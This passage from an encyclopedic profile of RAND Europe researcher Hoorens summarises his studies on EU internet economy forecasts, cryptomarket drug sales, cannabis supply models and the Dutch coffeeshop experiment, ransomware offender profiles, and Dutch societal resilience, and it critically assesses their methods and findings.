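The team estimated the size of the EU's "internet economy" in 2020 by adding up consumer purchases made online and all investment in internet technology. The total was €1,474 billion in the Realistic scenario and €1,877 billion in the Tipping Point scenario. These totals measure how much business passes through the internet, which is much more than the internet adds to the economy. For example, a pair of shoes bought online counts at its full price, even if the customer would otherwise have bought it in a shop. The team noted that it had made the calculations before the public debt crisis pushed Europe back into recession, and that they might look somewhat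 optimistic.

The team estimated that the partnership, if fully successful, could raise the EU's yearly output by €28 billion, or 0.24 per cent, in 2020. That is about 47 times the €600 million that the partners were to put in over five years. The ratio is so high because the team assumed that companies and households would take up the new technology, raising investment, purchases and productivity, and then used the model to calculate the effects on the whole economy. The model calculates how a productivity gain in one sector spreads to others, but it cannot test whether the programme will produce that gain. The team presented the €28 billion as the result under ideal conditions.

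The effect on jobs was less favourable. Employment would first peak in 2016, up by 42,000. From 2018 to 2022 it would be lower than without the programme, as wages caught up with productivity, before rising again.

The team also examined a possible successor programme, which it thought could add between €37 billion and €58 billion to output in 2025, depending on the scenario. Yearly output would rise by €460 billion by 2025 in the Tipping Point scenario or fall by €570 billion in Slow Motion, depending on Europe's recovery from the financial crisis. The gap of over €1,000 billion between these scenarios is roughly 20 times the programme's estimated effect.

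The Commission was funding both the partnership and the study, so it had an interest in a favourable answer. The headline figure favoured the programme, but the team also reported the temporary loss of jobs and calculated that an equivalent programme in the United States would have twice the effect on output. It attributed the difference to Europe's fragmented and rigid markets and to barriers to innovation. Its recommendations therefore went well beyond the partnership and included tax incentives for research, public investment in risky new companies, and common EU rules on matters such as data protection and value added tax. The team considered the future of the internet too uncertain for a single grand strategy.

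### Technology, skills and work

In the 2012 study, the team identified skills as a weak point. They cited research suggesting that the European technology industry might be unable to fill between 86,000 and 384,000 jobs by 2015, while people with outdated skills lost theirs. Employers looked for familiar skills, and many workers could not find a use for the ones they had. The team proposed supporting new businesses that would combine the abilities of young and older people, two groups with too little work.

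The same concern reappears in the 2013 study as a question about society as a whole. Hoorens and nine co-authors treated skills and connectivity as necessary for citizens to benefit from change, and employment was one of their five themes. The 2014 commentary suggests that they made no firm prediction about how technology would affect the number of jobs. In it, Guérin and Schweppenstedde wrote that the future of the labour market depended on advances in technology and management that had yet to occur. They did expect new technologies, together with ageing, to change what European welfare states provide.

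In 2015 RAND Europe published the evidence behind the study as a series of thematic reports. Hoorens was second author of *A growing and ageing population*, after Guerin, and third author of *Evolving patterns and impacts of migration*, after Kobzar and Hellgren, and of *The rise of a global middle class*, after Drabble and Ratzmann.

Other researchers wrote the reports on technology and on employment. *Employment and the changing labour market* (Janta, Ratzmann and colleagues, 2015) covers youth unemployment, older workers, the mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs, and the effects of new technology in the workplace. Two of its five authors, Barbara Janta and Jeremy Ghez, had worked with Hoorens on the 2013 study. Hoorens has made no known public statement on artificial intelligence.

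## Research on illicit markets and societal resilience

Hoorens has studied several illicit markets, including online drug sales, cannabis and cybercrime. Buyers and sellers in these markets don't publish sales figures, so researchers have to infer how large a market is and who takes part in it from the traces they leave. Governments that want to shrink an illicit market can enforce the ban or allow a legal trade and try to attract its customers.

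### The online drug trade

The study of online drug sales that Hoorens managed in 2016 was mainly about cryptomarkets, hidden websites that can be reached only with encryption software. As on eBay, users search listings, compare prices and rate sellers. The FBI closed the first big cryptomarket, Silk Road, in October 2013, and copycats replaced it within weeks. By 2016 there were about 50 cryptomarkets and vendor shops, according to the study's full report, *Internet-facilitated drugs trade* (Kruithof, Aldridge et al., 2016). Hoorens is the last of its six authors.

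The team used software to copy the listings on eight of the largest markets. Listings do not show how many people bought something, so the team estimated sales from the number of buyer reviews. A listing at $80 with 50 reviews in a month would count as $4,000 of revenue. The method misses buyers who leave no review, and a vendor who posts false reviews would inflate the estimate. It does not work for the ordinary web shops that sell designer drugs, because they show products and prices but no sign of transactions.

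The team estimated that cryptomarkets sold between $12 million and $21 million of illicit drugs in January 2016. RAND compares this with about $2.3 billion a month for the offline market in Europe alone. Transactions had tripled and revenue had doubled since the time of Silk Road, so the average sale was about a third smaller. Most sales were under $100. Sales above $1,000, which probably went to dealers, made up a quarter of the trade, compared with 18 per cent for those under $100. RAND's summary describes both figures as shares of transactions, but they make sense only as shares of revenue.

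Vendors who said they were operating from the Netherlands earned 7.1 per cent of the revenue, less than vendors in the United States, Britain, Australia or Germany, but the most per inhabitant. They made 23 per cent of the world's online sales of ecstasy and MDMA, but only 2 per cent of online cannabis sales.

The trade had grown despite police takedowns and "exit scams", in which a market's operators vanish with their customers' money. In *Drug Cryptomarkets in the 2020s* (2021), Horton-Eddison, Shortis and colleagues concluded that takedowns lead to more markets and do not reduce the trade. This finding weakens the case for one of the four police strategies that the 2016 team had set out, though the two studies are not fully independent because Judith Aldridge worked on both.

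### Alternatives to a commercial cannabis market

Governments have gone further in allowing a legal trade in cannabis than in any other drug. Decriminalising possession means no longer treating it as a crime, though governments may still impose fines, while legalising supply lets people produce or sell the drug under set rules. By 2023 about 180 million people lived in places that had legalised supply for non-medical use, most of them in American states and Canadian provinces where companies sell cannabis for profit.

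The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health paid RAND Europe to study alternatives to the commercial model of cannabis supply while it was preparing for local trials of legal supply. Pardal, Kilmer and colleagues reported the findings in *Alternatives to profit-maximising commercial models of cannabis supply for non-medical use* (2023), on which Hoorens is the sixth of eight authors. The team examined laws and policy documents, reviewed 27 research papers in detail and interviewed 14 experts.

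Competing companies offer users low prices and a wide choice, which is the quickest way to take customers from illegal dealers. But lower prices lead people to consume more. They also drive small firms out of business, and the large ones that remain can afford to advertise and lobby against regulation. The team warned that a government that starts with this model may find it hard to switch to another later.

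Home cultivation is the simplest alternative. The law typically allows two to six plants per grower, and Uruguay also requires growers to register. Cannabis social clubs are non-profit associations that grow cannabis only for their members. Uruguay limits each club to 45 members and Malta to 500. Small clubs keep their community character, but the authorities have many more of them to inspect. In the third model, the state sells cannabis itself, as some Canadian provinces do, or closely controls its sale. Uruguay's pharmacies are private businesses, but the government sets the price and decides what they can sell, to whom and in what quantity.

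The team also looked at models that existed only on paper, such as shops owned by a local community or by companies with a social purpose. It rated each model on several criteria, using earlier RAND work:

| Supply model | Quality control | Likelihood of promoting harmful use | Ability to shrink the illegal market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home cultivation | Limited | None | Very low |
| Cannabis social clubs | OK | None | Low, depending on coverage |
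| Government sales | Very good | Low to medium | Good, but may take longer |
| Other non-profit organisations | Very good | Low | Good |
| Companies with a social purpose | Very good | Low | Good |
| Profit-maximising companies | Good | Very high | Likely best |

Pardal and colleagues called these ratings "suggestive, not definitive". The ratings are expert judgements, and no jurisdiction had tried the fourth and fifth models for cannabis.

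Few effects had been measured. Two studies compared school students in Uruguay with students in Chile, where the law had not changed in the same way. One found that legalisation had no effect on use, and the other found a decrease among under-18s and a temporary rise in some kinds of use among those aged 18 to 21. A third study found more traffic crashes with injuries in parts of Uruguay where more people had registered to grow cannabis at home. In Ontario, emergency visits due to cannabis did not rise significantly in the first six months, when the only legal sellers were a government online store and a limited number of licensed shops. Visits rose sharply from early 2020, as many more shops opened, but Covid-19 arrived at the same time.

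Most places had also introduced several models together, so researchers could rarely tell which one had caused a change. The evidence from other industries is a little stronger. Norway banned its gambling machines in 2007 and introduced less addictive ones in 2009, and both calls to gambling helplines and referrals for treatment fell. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health concluded that there is little robust data, but that non-commercial models could prevent excessive commercialisation.

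### The Dutch experiment with legally grown cannabis

Since the 1970s, the Dutch authorities have tolerated cannabis sales in "coffeeshops" without legalising them, but growing the drug and delivering it to the shops have remained illegal. The Dutch call this the back-door problem. It leaves the supply open to criminals and the quality unchecked.

On 7 April 2025, coffeeshops in ten municipalities had to start buying their weed from licensed growers, of whom there may be up to ten. They could still buy illegal hash (cannabis resin) because the growers could not supply enough. That exception ended on 1 September, according to Dutch News' *Dutch hashish only in 10 towns as legal marijuana trial moves on* (2025), which put the number of shops at 80.

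RAND Europe, the research bureau Breuer&Intraval and the Trimbos Institute, which specialises in mental health and addiction, are evaluating the four-year experiment for the WODC, which commissioned the study. Hoorens is listed second, after Mennes, among the researchers who wrote the baseline report, *Study in support of the Controlled Cannabis Supply Chain Experiment*. The researchers compare the ten municipalities in the experiment with ten others where nothing has changed. If daily use rose by five percentage points in the first group and by three in the second, they would attribute two points to the experiment. This inference is valid only if use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the experiment, and if few customers travel between them.

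Hoorens presented the baseline results at a conference of the International Society for the Study of Drug Policy (2024). Of the coffeeshop customers surveyed, 73 per cent used cannabis daily or almost daily. Those who also bought elsewhere did so mainly because it was cheaper, so legal cannabis would have to compete with the illegal market on quality, variety and price.

Three weeks after the experiment began, Hoorens made a broader argument in a RAND commentary, *High Stakes* (2025). It draws on *International developments in cannabis policy for recreational use* (2024), an international comparison he wrote as lead author with Martinelli and colleagues. Hoorens thought the important question was how to organise regulated sales, not only whether they were possible. In most of the 24 American states with legal recreational cannabis, voters had approved it in a ballot and left the rest to the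 market. Companies there earn the most from the people who consume the most, so they have a reason to encourage heavy use. Hoorens saw the same pattern in alcohol and tobacco, and in the Dutch online gambling market, where legalisation had brought more players and more people in treatment.

The commentary offers several ways to avoid this. Vermont introduced legal sales in stages and made it easy for small, formerly illegal growers to take part. The Dutch government did the opposite by requiring a criminal records check. Quebec sells cannabis through a public monopoly, bans advertising and has set the minimum age at 21. Hoorens cited early findings that this had limited the harm to public health, particularly among young people. In a study included in the earlier RAND review, however, the share of Quebec patients aged 18 or over who used cannabis rose from 28 to 37 per cent after legalisation.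 The study covered only the first five months and had no comparison group.

Hoorens leaned towards non-commercial supply but did not choose between the models. He concluded the commentary by suggesting that the solution "may lie beyond the coffee shop model". A government that puts public health first may want tightly controlled supply without commercial interests, while one that mainly wants to reduce the illegal market may prefer shops that are easy to use and attentive to their customers. Either government should set measurable goals and check whether it has met them.

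One objection is that a legal supply protects only the people who use it. People who find the club or the state shop too expensive or inconvenient will go to a dealer, who checks neither the buyer's age nor the strength of the product. Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, estimates in *High Returns* that home growing and non-profit associations would capture 45 per cent of the market by the fifth year. It concedes that they would displace less of the illegal trade than a system with commercial shops. Since Transform supports legalisation, it has little reason to understate what clubs can do. The Dutch baseline also supports this objection, because dealers can most easily win back daily users who watch the price. Public health therefore depends partly on displacing the illegal market, and the two goals are harder to separate than the commentary implies. The objection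 applies more strongly to clubs and home growing than to government shops, which RAND rated as good at reducing the illegal market, though slower.

The experiment has so far gone fairly smoothly. In the first year, inspectors made 46 visits to the growers and recorded 42 violations, according to Dutch News' *One year of “legal” Dutch cannabis, with no signs of crime*. Almost all the violations involved faulty entries in the tracking system or poor site security, and the inspectors found no sign of criminal involvement.

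Mennes, Hoorens and colleagues published their first follow-up, *Onderzoek Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen*, in September 2026. According to RAND Europe's summary, *Evaluating the controlled cannabis supply chain experiment in the Netherlands*, the supply chain works and the shops offer more varieties than before. The price of weed has fallen more than in the comparison municipalities, and customers rate its value for money more highly. Hash has become more expensive, and growers have had trouble supplying enough varieties. Pien Metaal of the Transnational Institute, a think tank in Amsterdam, told Courthouse News that many consumers prefer Moroccan hash to the stronger and more expensive Dutch product.

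It is too early to say whether the experiment has changed cannabis use, health, safety or the illegal trade. The shops now also sell edibles, vapes and concentrates. Hoorens's commentary had linked highly potent products, mainly edibles, to cases of intoxication in America, so by that reasoning their arrival needs watching even in a small, regulated market. In its response to the follow-up, *Beleidsreactie bij onderzoek ‘Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen’* (2026), the Dutch cabinet says it wants to understand the effects on public order, safety, nuisance and public health. A broader evaluation is due around October 2027 and will inform the decision on what comes next.

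### Who the cybercriminals are

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the gangs that use it against Dutch organisations operate from Russia and its neighbours. Investigators know a good deal about how these gangs work but much less about the people in them. The Ministry of Justice and Security and the Public Prosecution Service therefore asked the WODC for an overview, and the WODC commissioned RAND Europe. Hoorens wrote the resulting report, *Daderprofielen van cybercriminelen uit Oost-Europa en Rusland* (2024) ("Offender profiles of cybercriminals from Eastern Europe and Russia"), with Nederveen, Silfversten and a third colleague, and is listed last.

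The team brought together eight experts from universities, law enforcement and the security industry for a workshop in The Hague on 9 April 2024. They discussed the offenders' backgrounds, motives and recruitment in turn. After each discussion, every expert rated the state of knowledge as high, moderate, limited or unknown, and the group then discussed the scores. The experts drew on police data, interviews with offenders, online forums and leaked chats, especially those of the ransomware group Conti.

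They thought that tens of thousands of people were probably involved, nearly all of them men and many of them well educated. Most seemed to have had no criminal record when they began, often as students. Their main motive was money. IT jobs pay less in Eastern Europe than in the West, and Russian hackers who leave Russian companies alone run little risk of arrest. Groups recruit mainly on online forums, and some ask for a CV, a covering letter, references and a record of Bitcoin earnings. Conti had a personnel department and an employee of the month, but most cybercriminals work freelance.

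The experts were most confident about economic motives, with four of the seven who voted rating knowledge of them as high. Six of seven rated knowledge of family life as limited. Payments leave traces and gangs recruit fairly openly, but nobody can study the home life of a person who has not been identified.

Much of this is based on what criminals write about themselves. They may lie or boast, and the talkative ones are over-represented. Few cases end in a conviction that could confirm the details, partly because Russia hardly cooperates. Nederveen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated the experts' insights and that the information might be unrepresentative. For example, the experts' impression that autism is common among these offenders does not establish how common it is, because autism cannot be diagnosed from chat logs.

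Even an accurate profile would not identify suspects, because many educated young men in the region enjoy computer games and very few of them commit extortion. The profile is more useful for prevention. The experts noted that the intellectual challenge of hacking also attracts people to legal security work, so understanding that appeal better could help steer some potential offenders away from crime.

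### Preparing Dutch society for a crisis

Cyberattacks are also among the threats in the resilience report that RAND Europe presented at the launch of its Dutch office. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand a crisis, keep functioning and recover. Hoorens had already recommended resilience to the EU in 2013, as a precaution against uncertain trends. By 2024, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, the advice concerned national security. Security Delta names Hoorens as an author of the report, and RAND credits Rebecca Lucas as an additional team member.

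The report's three themes are defence, economy and finance, and the involvement of society. Its main finding is that the Netherlands is not well enough prepared for crises such as cyberattacks, pandemics and economic disruption. RAND Europe's summary, *Strengthening Societal Resilience*, also points to the difficulty of keeping up public support and resources for defence, and to the economic pressure from the rivalry between China and the United States.

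The team drew on RAND Europe's earlier work on resilience and on the experience of other countries, notably Sweden, whose "total defence" model gives civilians as well as the armed forces a part in national defence. It arranged its recommendations around a cycle of four phases:

- **Prepare:** improve communication to build trust, and develop ways to measure resilience.
- **Absorb:** settle who does what in national and local government and in the private sector.
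- **Recover:** share resources with allies, and plan and rehearse for crises together.
- **Adapt and transform:** set up ways to mobilise the whole of society, and keep adjusting to new threats.

Hoorens argued that without coordination between government, companies and citizens, Dutch society would be "insufficiently prepared for future crises". Even if one of them prepares well, it can still fail if the others have not. In a long power cut, for example, a hospital can run on its generator only while someone delivers fuel, and the fuel company needs to know which roads are open and which customers come first. If households have stored water and food, the emergency services can attend to people who cannot look after themselves.

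These recommendations are so general that few people would disagree with them. An official who reads "Enhance communication at all levels" would not know what to do or what to give up in exchange. Measuring resilience is the most useful proposal, because without a measure nobody can tell whether the others have worked.

Two months later, ministers sent parliament a letter on resilience to military and hybrid threats (hybrid threats are hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage or disinformation). The approach is close to RAND Europe's. *Government working to boost resilience to military and hybrid threats* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) describes a resilient society as one in which government, public and private partners, civil society and ordinary people can withstand disruption, absorb its impact and recover. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the idea was already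 common in The Hague and the letter also cites the intelligence services, two official advisory councils and NATO's resilience objectives (Government of the Netherlands, 2024).

In August 2025 the government acted on the advice to communicate by producing a communications strategy and planning a multi-year public awareness campaign. NCTV's *Boosting societal resilience in the Netherlands* (2025) acknowledges that parts of the strategy were further advanced than the policy itself, which was still unfinished.

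RAND Europe's *Lessons from war economies for a resilient Dutch society* again called for integrating ministries more closely and adopting elements of the Scandinavian model.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX (2026) objected to the overall direction of Dutch security policy. It argued that the government's 2018 strategy treated social cohesion, human rights and resilient societies as conditions for lasting security, but that the new documents define security mainly by geopolitical threats and make its social side an afterthought.
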